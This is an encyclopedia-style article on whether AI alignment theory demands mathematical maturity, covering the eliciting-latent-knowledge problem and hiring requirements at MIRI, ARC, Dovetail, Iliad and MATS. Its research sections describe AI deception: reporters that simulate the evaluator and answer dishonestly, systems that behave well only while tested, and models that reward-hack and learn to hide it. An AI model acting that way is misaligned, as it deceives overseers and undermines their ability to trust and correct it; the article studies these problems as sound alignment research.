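# Mathematical maturity as an entry requirement for AI alignment theory

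## Alignment theory and the meaning of mathematical maturity

Alignment theory is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, using definitions, models, arguments and proofs more than experiments. Several organisations in the field choose applicants largely on mathematical strength, and some ask for written proofs. Researchers disagree about whether the work needs that much mathematics and whether the tests identify people who can do the work. The quality in question is usually called mathematical maturity, a term that mathematicians use often but seldom define.

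Alignment theory has a mathematical part and a conceptual part. In the mathematical part, researchers build formal models of agents or of learning and try to prove non-trivial theorems about them. In the conceptual part, they state problems in words, propose solutions and look for cases where the solutions fail. According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a career guide from 2022, mathematical work tends to end in a theorem or a new framework, whereas conceptual researchers use mathematics to tell whether they have solved a problem. Both kinds of work can address the same problem, such as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it internally believes.

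### A proposal and the case that defeats it

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond by running a vault full of sensors and machinery. At its core is a predictor, which takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to it. But some actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera lead to footage that looks just as good. The predictor must in some sense register the tampering, since otherwise it could not work out what the camera would show. The ELK problem is to find a way to train the model to report this tampering to us.

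The first proposal, the one most people would try, is to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train the reporter only on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the right answer, and hope it will still answer honestly in situations they can't follow.

To defeat the proposal, Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that training could produce. They suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilities. The "direct translator" looks up the predictor's variables and converts them into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what sits at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and says where it is. The "human simulator" ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It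 uses the footage and the actions to calculate what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters give the same answers to every training question, so they have the same error score, and nothing in the data favours the direct translator, which is the honest one. If the vault's actions later involve a trick that no human would spot, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

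ARC treats this exchange as one round of a game between a "builder", who proposes training methods, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where they fail. In later rounds the builder lets the person who planned the tampering label the data, and the breaker replies with a reporter that draws the best possible inferences within human concepts. The builder then uses AI assistants to widen human understanding. The breaker answers that ordinary training might acquire knowledge with less computation than any process of explaining it to people, so human understanding would lag behind given the same amount of computation. Finally the builder has people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, and the breaker replies that such a model may contain nothing corresponding to "diamond". ARC calls this last problem ontology mismatch.

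These rounds contain no theorems, but the standard of argument is strict. A breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues compare their informal steps to a mathematician's informal proof, in which details may stay vague as long as someone could supply them on request. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a training method for language models, still uses the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" to describe the problem.

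### A definition and a theorem

More than four years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restated the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, graphs whose nodes represent chance events, an agent's decisions and the reward it receives. In the paper's running example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports leave out sunshine, but the system can guess it well because it affects the measurements. The developers can't check that guess, and no arrow in the diagram runs from sunshine to the reward.

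With this apparatus they can say what honesty is. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the value that the agent itself thinks most probable, given what it observes:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ

Here Pr_A is probability according to the agent's own model of the world. Solving ELK then means specifying a training strategy that produces an agent which can answer questions, performs optimally however conditions change, and is honest. The paper shows that in suitable environments, a capable enough agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to train honesty.

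Their main theorem shows how the route can fail. Suppose the evaluator who marks the answers never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it. Throughout training, giving the true answer and giving the answer the evaluator believes earn the same reward, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals. A training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may therefore return one that simulates the evaluator, and that agent will answer dishonestly where the evaluator errs. A companion result shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every optimally performing agent simulates the evaluator.

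The argument resembles one in the 2021 report, but Friedl and colleagues define its scope exactly. Their theorem applies only to strategies that are indifferent between capable agents, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model or otherwise favour honest agents. The proof also assumes that humans and the AI system share one set of variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch, the difficulty on which ARC's exchange had ended. It therefore covers less than the conceptual work that found the obstacle, but it establishes when part of that obstacle is unavoidable.

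### What mathematicians mean by maturity

Other disciplines seem to have no equivalent of "mathematical maturity." *Using Mathematical Maturity to Shape our Teaching, our Careers and our Departments* (2014), an essay by a mathematician who mentored new faculty in all subjects at Williams College, identifies only one possible exception, the "language readiness" of foreign-language departments.

*Mathematical maturity* (Soutter, McKubre-Jordens and Brogt, 2018), a New Zealand study, reviews the sparse literature on the term and reports a survey of professional mathematicians with 93 usable replies. Most respondents described habits of thought: abstract reasoning, fluency in mathematical language, and a sense of where a problem sits in a wider context. Many mentioned proofs, and others named traits such as patience, curiosity and independence. The researchers recruited respondents through their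 own contacts and a large conference, so the proportions are weak evidence of what mathematicians in general think. The writers covered in the review also disagree about who can be called mathematically mature. Steven Krantz does not expect even most doctoral students to reach that point, while others apply the term to school pupils. The study concludes that mathematical maturity amounts to expertise in general and is too vague to guide teaching.

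Braun (2019), in *Precise Definitions of Mathematical Maturity*, proposes separating what students understand from how they work and how they feel about the work. He divides these further into conceptual understanding, procedural fluency, skill at formulating problems, reasoning, and a belief that effort is worthwhile. A student who computes a derivative correctly but can't use it to find a tangent line has procedural fluency but lacks conceptual understanding. Another student may have good technique but give up too easily. A teacher might call both of them immature, though they lack different things.

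For alignment theory, mathematical maturity can be defined more narrowly as an ease with definitions, proofs and abstraction that carries over to unfamiliar mathematics. The Fields medallist Terence Tao's account of mathematical education shows where this ease comes from, although, as Soutter and colleagues note, he does not use the word "maturity" there. In the pre-rigorous stage, students learn through examples, computation and loose intuition. In the rigorous stage, typically late in an undergraduate degree and early in graduate school, they learn to work from precise definitions. In the post-rigorous stage, they return to intuition and the big picture, and can turn a rough argument into a proof when they need one. *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), a commentary from the philosophy of mathematics, gives the end of graduate study as the ideal time to reach this last stage.

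In ELK, for example, a pre-rigorous reader might accept the first proposal because honest answers seem the natural thing for a model to learn. A reader at the rigorous stage could check the 2026 proof line by line. A post-rigorous reader would notice, before anyone had written a definition, that the training process cannot distinguish between two reporters with the same error score, and would know roughly what a theorem to that effect would need to assume. ARC's rule that vague steps must survive a request for detail requires this kind of thinking. Good conceptual work can therefore depend on mathematical maturity without containing any visible mathematics, and pre-rigorous and post-rigorous arguments can look much alike on the page. The difference may become clear only when someone presses for precision.

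How people reach the third stage is less clear. *a tale of two rigours*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, complains that universities teach it by pairing students with supervisors and hoping that the students pick something up.

Courses, contest results and doctorates are used as proxies for mathematical maturity, but none is equivalent to it. Courses teach content, but a student can pass many of them by memorising methods. Contest problems are short, and contestants know that a neat solution exists, whereas research problems may take months and may be badly posed. Tao (2007) argues in *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?* that professional mathematics is very different from competitions because its aim is understanding, not maximising a score. A doctorate usually trains people in research, but most doctoral students fall short of maturity by Krantz's demanding standard, and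 many people without a doctorate meet a looser one.

A record of original theorems is the strongest of these signs because it directly demonstrates the ability to state and prove new, non-trivial results. That research-level ability is more than maturity in the narrow sense, and the lack of such a record proves little about someone who has never had the time or supervision to try. Not all mathematicians regard theorems as the point of mathematics. In a 2010 answer to a discouraged student, which the American Mathematical Society reprinted beside Tao's essay, William Thurston wrote that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "Not theorems, by themselves."

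### Four claims about mathematics and alignment

People who say that alignment theory "needs mathematicians" may be making any of four claims, which differ in strength and in what evidence would refute them.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can contribute to alignment without research-level mathematics. | One clear contribution, of any kind, by a person who lacks it. |
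| Nobody can contribute to a given research agenda without it. | One clear contribution to that agenda by a person who lacks it. |
| Mathematical skill is a good sign of other abilities that the work needs. | Data showing that, among otherwise similar applicants, mathematical skill does not predict the quality of their non-mathematical work. |
| Mathematical skill helps. | Data showing that people who learn more mathematics do no better work afterwards than comparable people who don't. |

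The first claim is the easiest to refute and appears least often in published job requirements. Refuting it takes evidence about people, not just a paper without theorems. The 2021 ELK report shows that a contribution can consist of a proposal and a counterexample, but its authors may have needed mathematical training to find them. Careers and open contests, such as the prizes later offered for ELK proposals, are therefore more informative than the contents of papers.

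The second claim has to be judged separately for each research agenda, and for some it is close to true by definition. A group whose whole output is new theorems needs people who can prove them. People disagree about agendas in which theorems are a means to something else. It also matters whether the claim applies to every member of a group or to the group as a whole, since one person can find the counterexample and another can formalise it. Tao makes the related point that concluding only the best mathematicians should do mathematics mistakes absolute advantage for comparative advantage.

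The third claim does not depend on theorems appearing in the work. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* makes a version of it when advising readers on their fit for theoretical research. It says that being able to get into a top doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science, had they aimed for it as undergraduates, is "a good sign". It also says that a theoretical research lead does not need a PhD, though one is helpful. A sign can be reliable without being a cause, so this claim could hold even if studying more mathematics improved nobody's alignment research.

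The fourth claim is hard to dispute, but it does little to support an entry requirement. If mathematics merely helps, an employer has reason to count it in an applicant's favor, along with anything else that helps, but no reason to reject everyone who lacks it.

### Why a needed skill can make a poor screen

Even if the second claim is true of some agenda, whether the group should use a mathematics test to screen out applicants depends on who applies and how well the test measures the skill.

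Soutter and colleagues cite an earlier author's finding that the literature contains no instrument for assessing mathematical maturity. The mathematicians they asked most often suggested measuring it with tests and exam questions, but recognising it by talking with students and watching them work. Soutter and colleagues advise against using maturity even as an informal prerequisite for university courses. Employers can set longer and stranger problems than examiners can, but a written hiring test may still miss some of what experienced mathematicians notice in conversation.

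An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10 of 100 applicants could do the job, and that all 10 are mathematically mature, as are 40 of the others. A perfect test of maturity would pass 50 people and raise the share who are suitable from 10 per cent to 20 per cent. A test that passes 70 per cent of the mature applicants and 20 per cent of the rest would pass 45 people. If its results among the mature are unrelated to the other qualities the job needs, 7 of those 45 would be suitable, or about 16 per cent, and the test would turn away 3 of the 10 people who could do the job.

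Even a perfect test of mathematical maturity would do little if 90 of the 100 applicants were already mature, perhaps because the advertisement had put off most others. It would raise the share of suitable people only from one in ten to one in nine. If the job needs only a certain level of mathematics, ranking applicants by score favors those who know more than the work requires, perhaps over people who are better at finding the right problem. And if a capable recruit could learn the missing mathematics in a few months, testing on the day of application is too early.

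Conversely, if the third claim is true, a proof test could be a good screen for a job that doesn't involve writing proofs.

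## What theory organisations ask of applicants

Published entry requirements in alignment theory range from a track record of original theorems to no qualifications at all. They differ between research agendas, and some have changed with the research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published such requirements for the longest time. By 2013 it was presenting alignment as a mathematical problem.

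### MIRI from 2013 to 2024

Louie Helm (2013) wrote *Course recommendations for Friendliness* for aspiring researchers in what MIRI then called "Friendly AI". He said he had first thought of it as a programming problem, but that it was "mostly a math problem" because nobody had yet formalised most of the theory of self-reference and decision-making. He recommended university courses in subjects such as set theory, mathematical logic and quantum computing, along with cognitive science and the study of biases in human judgement. He added that anyone who had already taken most of these courses should write to MIRI, which rarely heard from such people.

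Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, added in the discussion below the list that most of the open problems were still philosophy. He expected researchers to turn them into mathematics, sometimes new mathematics, and said that MIRI was not looking for great programmers at that stage. One reader objected that existing mathematics could probably express most of the problems, and that it was too early to predict "fundamental" new mathematics. Another argued that only a mathematical theory would be accurate enough and that non-mathematicians probably couldn't develop one, though this was a reader's opinion and not a condition of employment.

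The argument also omits formalisation. If the problems begin as philosophy, someone has to find the right definitions before anyone can prove anything, and a talent for proofs may not be enough for that. MIRI seems to have known this. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, its November 2013 essay, says people are fairly skilled at turning mathematics into engineering but much less skilled at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out.

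Muehlhauser had another reason to favour technical work. In October 2013 he told a group of outside critics that technical problems attracted very intelligent people more easily than strategy research did (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*). He wanted those people to think about strategy too. Mathematics was thus partly a way to find and attract people of high general ability. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the critics, answered that people have different relevant skills and that he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best ones for this work.

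When MIRI (2014) advertised for "math researchers" in February 2014, it told applicants to apply for a research workshop, not for the job. The following month, MIRI (2014) introduced two researchers who had come through its workshops, without mentioning a degree for either. Benja Fallenstein had attended four workshops and contributed to several new results. Nate Soares had worked through much of the course list in time for the December 2013 workshop, where he showed that he could contribute in several ways, including by writing.

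Soares later replaced the course list with *A Guide to MIRI's Research* (2015), which described the work as much closer to pure mathematics than to software engineering or practical machine learning. Yet the basics he recommended were mostly introductory: set theory, computability and logic, and probability, often only the opening chapters of a textbook. Researchers usually joined by attending a workshop or by making progress on an open problem and telling MIRI about it.

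A note added to the guide in 2019 quotes Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher in agent foundations, the part of alignment theory that seeks a mathematical and philosophical account of goal-directed systems. Asked what mathematics to study, Garrabrant said he had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. His other answer was to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems, which guarantee that certain transformations leave at least one point unchanged. This is advice to acquire breadth and maturity, though solving one of MIRI's open problems might take much more.

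MIRI's needs had begun to shift by then. *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) advertised a post developing software that could prove theorems about systems with similar powers of deduction. Applicants needed experience of functional programming, preferably in languages such as Coq or Lean, whose type systems can express mathematical statements. MIRI's *2018 Update* then described an attempt to clear up the same kind of theoretical confusion with software and experiments. By March 2019 the guide invited software engineers to apply even if they knew nothing about MIRI's research.

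MIRI recounted this period in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. It had focused on agent foundations from 2013 and on engineering-heavy projects from 2017 to 2020. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022, then prioritised policy and public communication.

In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with restricted funding. Because MIRI's stated reason was a lack of time, the closure is weak evidence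 on whether it had recruited the wrong people or asked too much mathematics of them.

### ARC's growing need for theory

ARC published its ELK report at the end of 2021, and its early job advertisement fits the informal style of that work. In early 2022 ARC had two research staff, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted to hire one or two more. Above all, it wanted people who were excited to propose algorithms and counterexamples like those in the report. Anyone could apply, including people with no research background or a background in another field.

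ARC listed creativity first among the qualities that would make someone an especially good fit, and gave as an example having ideas about ELK "even if they don't work". It also valued experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts, and any one of these would count. Broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science would help because researchers often took test cases and counterexamples from those fields. Finally, ARC favoured people who had thought a lot about alignment, especially of very powerful systems.

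By the summer of 2023 ARC said it had "more of a need" for applicants with a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, because its work had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. For about a year it had been trying to formalise heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs in that a machine could check them but, unlike proofs, can be overturned by further considerations. ARC hoped to use such an argument to explain a neural network's behaviour in training, and then to flag new inputs on which its behaviour has a different explanation. This might catch tampering like that in the ELK report's vault example.

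Some of ARC's problems were now purely mathematical, such as questions about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Others were still informal, and many lay between the two. Applicants still did not need a research record, and ARC welcomed people with relevant training who had never worked on alignment. But it expected to make direct offers of permanent posts only to people with "a legible research track-record". Others could come as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to invite about half of them to stay.

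On its 2026 hiring page, ARC says that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background. Practical machine learning experience is a plus but not required. Most team members start as visitors, typically for ten weeks, and direct entry to a permanent post has "significantly higher requirements". ARC is also taking expressions of interest from engineers who would automate parts of its research.

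Between 2022 and 2026, mathematical training went from being one of several things that would help to being the usual background of people who succeed. ARC explained in 2023 that its problems had changed, a reason specific to its own agenda. It did not say that the earlier, less mathematical work had been a mistake.

### A record of original theorems

The strictest requirement comes from Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of learning agents from which alignment results could follow. In 2022 Kosoy advertised for a researcher to work with her at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli charity. Candidates needed a track record in mathematical research that included proving non-trivial original theorems. She said the typical candidate would have a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical computer science or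 theoretical physics, but that she required the knowledge and skills, not the diploma. In the comments, she said that knowledge of alignment was beneficial but not strictly necessary.

The requirement fits the job description. Kosoy expected the researcher to produce results with little or no guidance and write them up for publication, and nearly all of the nine example problems called for new mathematics. One concerned reinforcement learning with "traps", which are mistakes that an agent can never undo. Trial and error is dangerous in such an environment because one trial may end all further learning. An agent could instead calculate the best policy given its beliefs about the environment, but this is intractable if it must consider every possible policy. Kosoy suggested asking how hard the calculation becomes if the agent considers only policies that need limited memory. Someone who had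 never proved a new theorem would be a risky choice for that problem, particularly without a supervisor.

Kosoy kept the condition when she offered to mentor fellows in the summer of 2026, though the typical applicant was now a doctoral student or postdoc. The requirement fits these fellows' work less closely. A typical project was to explain an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or with more rigour, possibly proving some basic results. Many people who have never published a theorem could do that. But Kosoy also hoped to keep exceptional fellows on as researchers, and a record of theorems may matter more for that work.

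Kosoy's requirement formally applies only to the learning-theoretic agenda. But she has called that agenda the last best chance of solving the technical problem, and she values other agendas mostly where they can be combined with it. On that view, people who can't contribute to the learning-theoretic agenda can't contribute much to technical alignment. Someone who thinks several approaches are promising can accept her requirement without drawing that conclusion.

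### Iliad and Dovetail

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, uses mathematics more openly as a general criterion. It said it would select applicants for its programmes in the second half of 2026 on "estimated mathematical strength". These programmes included a three-month research fellowship and several "Intensives", which are taught introductions to technical alignment lasting three or four weeks.

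A fellowship in applied mathematics selects for mathematical maturity because the work requires it. When a taught course uses the same criterion, the reason must be different, perhaps a belief that mathematically strong students will learn the material faster or do better research afterwards. That belief may be right, but it is a prediction about students, not a requirement of the course content.

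Iliad's criterion also sets no fixed level. The strength required depends on who else applies and how many places there are, and Iliad later added three more fellowship cohorts, partly because of the number and quality of its applicants. The application form takes about ten minutes, and Iliad advised people who expected their CV to become materially stronger to consider waiting before applying. So Iliad probably judges mathematical strength by credentials and other proxies, at least at the first stage.

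Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, instead describes the minimum that applicants need. It opened its 2025 fellowship to everyone from undergraduates enthusiastic about mathematics to postdocs, as well as people outside academia. But it added in a footnote that applicants had to be ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics, and that the undergraduates the organisers had met at that level had all gone beyond what a science degree teaches. Dovetail required no particular knowledge past that point, since "no one is an expert in agent foundations", and called the quality it wanted mathematical maturity.

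The example projects suit this range of people. A fellow could write an explanation of a known theorem or review the literature on how two formalisms differ. A more ambitious project would be to take a recent proof that any agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain a model of its environment, and look for a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result. Dovetail wants mathematical results, but says that almost all of its ideas are "pre-mathematical" and that the first step is to translate them into a suitable formalism.

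For its 2026 round, Dovetail kept the same range and the same footnote, but its funding now limited it to people living in the UK. That April, however, a notice in the bulletin of the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) said Dovetail was seeking people with "strong mathematical research ability", whatever their experience of AI safety. This wording might well deter an enthusiastic undergraduate who would have applied after reading Dovetail's own announcement.

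### Streams within one fellowship

MATS, an educational non-profit, runs fellowships in which new researchers work with established mentors. According to MATS, its autumn 2026 round lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. Applicants choose a track, such as theory or policy, and then one or more "streams" within it, each led by a mentor or a group.

For the theory track as a whole, MATS wants "serious mathematical maturity" and fluency in formal reasoning. It says strong candidates have come from formal philosophy and economic theory as well as mathematics, computer science and physics, and that background matters less than a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work.

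The streams vary much more than that description suggests. On MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page, ARC requires good technical communication and a background in mathematics, physics or computer science "at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university". It doesn't say that applicants must have attended such a university. ARC only prefers the ability to do productive research without a formal problem statement, although that is close to what it most wanted in 2022.

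A stream on the theory of deep learning asks for a background in nonlinear dynamical systems or the tools of statistical physics. Simplex, a group that studies how neural networks represent the world, looks for significant experience in engineering or in research, such as a doctorate in any field. Abram Demski, who works on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, wants philosophical as well as mathematical skill. A stream on AI welfare looks for people who already have ideas about what gives a being moral status.

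Two streams have no formal requirements. One, whose listed requirements are "None", aims to make AI models better at conceptual questions, where there is no clear ground truth but argument can still make progress. The other is Richard Ngo's. He wants a theory of intelligence that covers how agents model, merge with and threaten one another, and he is looking for "very clear and curious thinking", which applicants can show in many ways.

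MATS may still screen applicants to these two streams for mathematics. It gives track-specific evaluations and reviews applications centrally before the streams make their own assessments. If the central reviewers apply the track's general description strictly, they could turn away a clear thinker with little mathematics before Ngo sees the application.

### Which claims the requirements support

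The table lists the main requirements with the claims about mathematics that they support. In the last column, "maturity" is a weaker condition than "research-level mathematics".

| Body and date | Role | Required | Only preferred, or typical | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | Mathematical researcher | A place at a research workshop first | Most subjects on the 2013 course list | The agenda needs mathematicians, at an unstated level |
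| MIRI, 2016 | Research fellow in type theory | Functional programming | Languages with dependent types, such as Coq or Lean | None directly; the skill is programming |
| ARC, early 2022 | Researcher or intern | Excitement about the work | Creativity; algorithms, theorems or formalised concepts; broad knowledge | Mathematics helps |
| Kosoy, 2022 | Researcher | Non-trivial original theorems | Doctorate; learning theory or related fields | The agenda needs research-level mathematics |
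| ARC, 2023 | Visiting or permanent researcher | A research record, for direct permanent entry only | Strong theoretical background | Mathematics helps, and more than before |
| Dovetail, 2025 and 2026 | Research fellow | Readiness for research at graduate level; UK residence in 2026 | No particular further knowledge | The agenda needs maturity |
| ARC, 2026 | Visiting researcher | No fixed minimum | Strong theoretical background; practical machine learning | Mathematics helps, or is a sign of ability |
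| Iliad, 2026 | Student or research fellow | Selection on estimated mathematical strength | None listed | Mathematics is a sign of ability |
| MATS, ARC stream, 2026 | Fellow | Maturity, at strong undergraduate level | Research without formal problem statements; relevant theory | The agenda needs maturity |
| MATS, Ngo's stream, 2026 | Fellow | No qualifications | Clear and curious thinking | None |

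Only Kosoy requires research-level mathematics, and only for joining a particular agenda, not for contributing to alignment in general. Dovetail and ARC's MATS stream set a lower bar, which a very good undergraduate could meet. Most of these groups therefore can't be faulted for demanding research mathematicians, though a critic could still argue that even mathematical maturity is too much to ask.

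The last column is an interpretation. An employer may require mathematics because the work is impossible without it, because it saves time on training, or because it reduces the number of applications. The requirement would be worded the same way in each case. The interpretation is most certain for ARC in 2023 and Kosoy in 2022, because they tied their requirements to specific problems. It is least certain for Iliad, which published a criterion with little explanation.

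### From advertisement to appointment

Job advertisements can't show whom an organisation hires or why. ARC comes closest when it says that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, but that doesn't show how much the background improves an applicant's chances. If nearly all applicants have it, most successful candidates would too, even if ARC ignored it when hiring. Working out its effect would require knowing what share of rejected applicants also had it.

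Kosoy posted her job advertisement on forums for people already interested in alignment or effective altruism. When a reader suggested a job site for mathematicians, she said she planned to advertise more widely later but did not yet understand the academic job market well enough. The advertisement may therefore have reached few of the people who could meet its requirement for original theorems.

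Dovetail's organiser has published an account of an earlier selection round, in which mathematics was one of several reasons for rejecting applicants. Dovetail received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow joined automatically from a previous project. Some of the rejected applicants had too little mathematics, while others had too much, or were too far along in their careers, for the organiser to help them. He also rejected people whose interests were too far from his own and people who were clearly not there for agent foundations. He doesn't say how many fell into each group, and 14 applicants would be too few to generalise from.

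Staff can also have more training than the stated minimum. MATS reports that Eric Neyman, a mentor on ARC's stream, was a doctoral student at Columbia before he joined, and that George Robinson, another mentor, was a doctoral student in algebraic number theory at Oxford. Their backgrounds suggest that someone who just meets the undergraduate-level requirement for fellows may find most colleagues far better trained.

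An ARC advertisement usually leads to a trial rather than a permanent job. In a later posting, ARC says it expects to invite between a third and a half of its visiting researchers to stay, although all of them will have met its published requirements and passed its tests. By then ARC has watched each of them work for weeks, so it can judge qualities that an application form doesn't record.

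## The arguments for and against requiring research mathematics

Few of the organisations that ask for mathematics explain at length why they need it. Researchers have argued about the requirement mostly in essays and forum discussions. Some of their arguments would justify asking for original theorems, while others would justify asking only for the ability to follow a proof.

### Arguments for the requirement

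The most ambitious argument for requiring research mathematics is that experiments can't show whether a far more capable AI system should be trusted. Researchers can only test systems that already exist, and a far more capable one may behave differently from its predecessors. It may even recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts. A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried, so on this view, checking such a system before trusting it requires proofs and people who can produce them.

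MATS recruits for its theory track on the assumption that scaling up today's experimental methods won't settle questions about agency, trust and the structure of cognition. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, Dalrymple (2023) suggested that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might let people benefit from powerful AI without coming to harm.

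Some recent evidence suggests that experiments can mislead. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalties sometimes teach the models to cheat more cleverly rather than to stop. An experimenter who sees less cheating after a penalty can't easily tell whether the model has stopped or has become better at hiding it. Even so, Wiblin describes ARC's theoretical work as a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely, which is a weaker claim than saying only proofs will work.

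A proof is about a mathematical model, and someone still has to argue that the model fits the system and its surroundings. In the 2025 edition of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, Yudkowsky imagines showing people in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical regularities they don't know about. They might have used the physics of their day to prove, validly, that the machine could not cool a room. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about ELK has this kind of limit because it assumes that people and the AI system share the same variables.

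The argument also establishes only that the field needs some people who can prove theorems, not that every researcher must be able to.

Other defenders of mathematics value it as a sign of good ideas. Nobody has yet aligned a system far more capable than people, so reviewers can't judge an idea by whether it worked. It's easy to write plausible prose about a shallow idea, but such an idea seldom leads to a good theorem, and readers can still check a theorem decades later. On this view, good mathematics is the best sign that an idea will last, so an organisation that wants lasting ideas should hire people who produce it.

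Supporters of the requirement grant that some good alignment research contains no mathematics. They also grant that telling good mathematics from bad takes inside knowledge of the subject, which weakens their argument considerably. Theorems were supposed to reduce the need for judgement, but a referee who has confirmed that a theorem follows from its assumptions must still judge whether those assumptions describe anything dangerous.

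ELK is also an awkward case for this view, because Christiano and his co-authors stated the problem more than four years before Friedl and colleagues proved their theorem about it. An employer that recognised ideas only by their theorems would have overlooked it. If good mathematics is a sign of good work, that is a stronger reason to reward theorems once they exist, for instance with a prize, than to turn away someone who has not yet had the chance to prove any.

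Kosoy's argument is more practical. She believes that the learning-theoretic agenda has many problems people could work on now and in parallel, and that it mainly lacks researchers. Because experienced supervisors have little time, the agenda should recruit people who can start with little help, and in practice those are people who have proved new theorems before.

The conclusion is hard to fault for an agenda that already has well-posed problems. How widely it applies across alignment theory depends on how many other agendas have them too. MATS warns applicants to its theory track that finding the right formalisation is part of the work, so many of its mentors presumably don't have a finished list of problems. A problem may also be well posed only because someone has simplified away the part that made it important.

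A last argument is that researchers need to be able to read proofs. A researcher who can't follow a proof can't tell whether a colleague's result is correct, and so can't build on it safely or object to it usefully. In his description for MATS, Demski expects someone with great philosophical depth but almost no mathematics to struggle "to produce or evaluate proofs".

Evaluating a result means checking whether the theorem follows from the assumptions and whether the assumptions are the right ones. Different people can do these checks. Someone who understands the definitions in the 2026 ELK paper could object to its assumption of shared variables without having followed the proof, while a colleague checks the steps. This division of labour can fail when an assumption is hidden in the middle of a proof, where only a reader who works through it will find it. But people can follow a proof without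 having proved original theorems themselves, so the need to evaluate results justifies requiring at most mathematical maturity.

### Arguments against it

Critics most often argue that the field is short of a different skill, the ability to turn philosophy into mathematics. Their argument combines MIRI's 2013 view that this is the hard step with the premise that mathematical training mostly gives students problems that somebody else has stated. If both are true, a test of proofs measures a skill that the field already has in reasonable supply rather than the one it lacks.

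Arrow's impossibility theorem illustrates the difference. It states that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. An undergraduate can follow the proof. The harder part was asking whether any method could meet such conditions, and finding a list weak enough to accept but strong enough to yield a contradiction.

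Research mathematicians can fairly reply that they do this all the time. Many of the most admired are famous for opening up new subjects by inventing definitions and asking new questions. The second premise is therefore true of coursework and contests but much less true of research, and the argument is stronger against a timed proof test than against Kosoy's demand for original theorems. Still, mathematicians judge a new definition largely by the theorems it leads to, while an alignment researcher has to judge whether it captures the danger. A definition could lead to beautiful theorems and still fail to capture the danger.

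In the original 2022 version of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues against relying on people already recognised as geniuses in other fields. Such people, he says, usually come from fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is good. Alignment provides little such feedback, and people who do great work with it may not do great work without it. They would probably not know where the real difficulties lie or be able to tell good alignment research from bad, and the people paying them mostly couldn't either. He concludes that nobody can pay a group of recognised geniuses several million dollars each and expect great alignment research in return. He concedes that very talented people have a better chance than a random person, especially if they are young, truly interested and have done the reading.

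Pure mathematics only partly fits the first premise. A finished proof is right or wrong, but a mathematician may work for years without knowing whether an approach will lead to one. The objection is also weak against Kosoy's requirement, because someone working on a precise problem gets much the same feedback as any other mathematician.

Yudkowsky does see some value in mathematical talent. In the edition that MIRI updated in 2025, he describes a world that survives advanced AI as one in which half the people going into string theory chose alignment instead "and made real progress there". String theory is among the most mathematical parts of physics and gives its researchers very little experimental feedback. Most people going into it are at the start of their careers. He seems to think that talented theorists could do alignment work if they chose it early and for its own sake, and that hiring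 them later for their reputations is a poor substitute.

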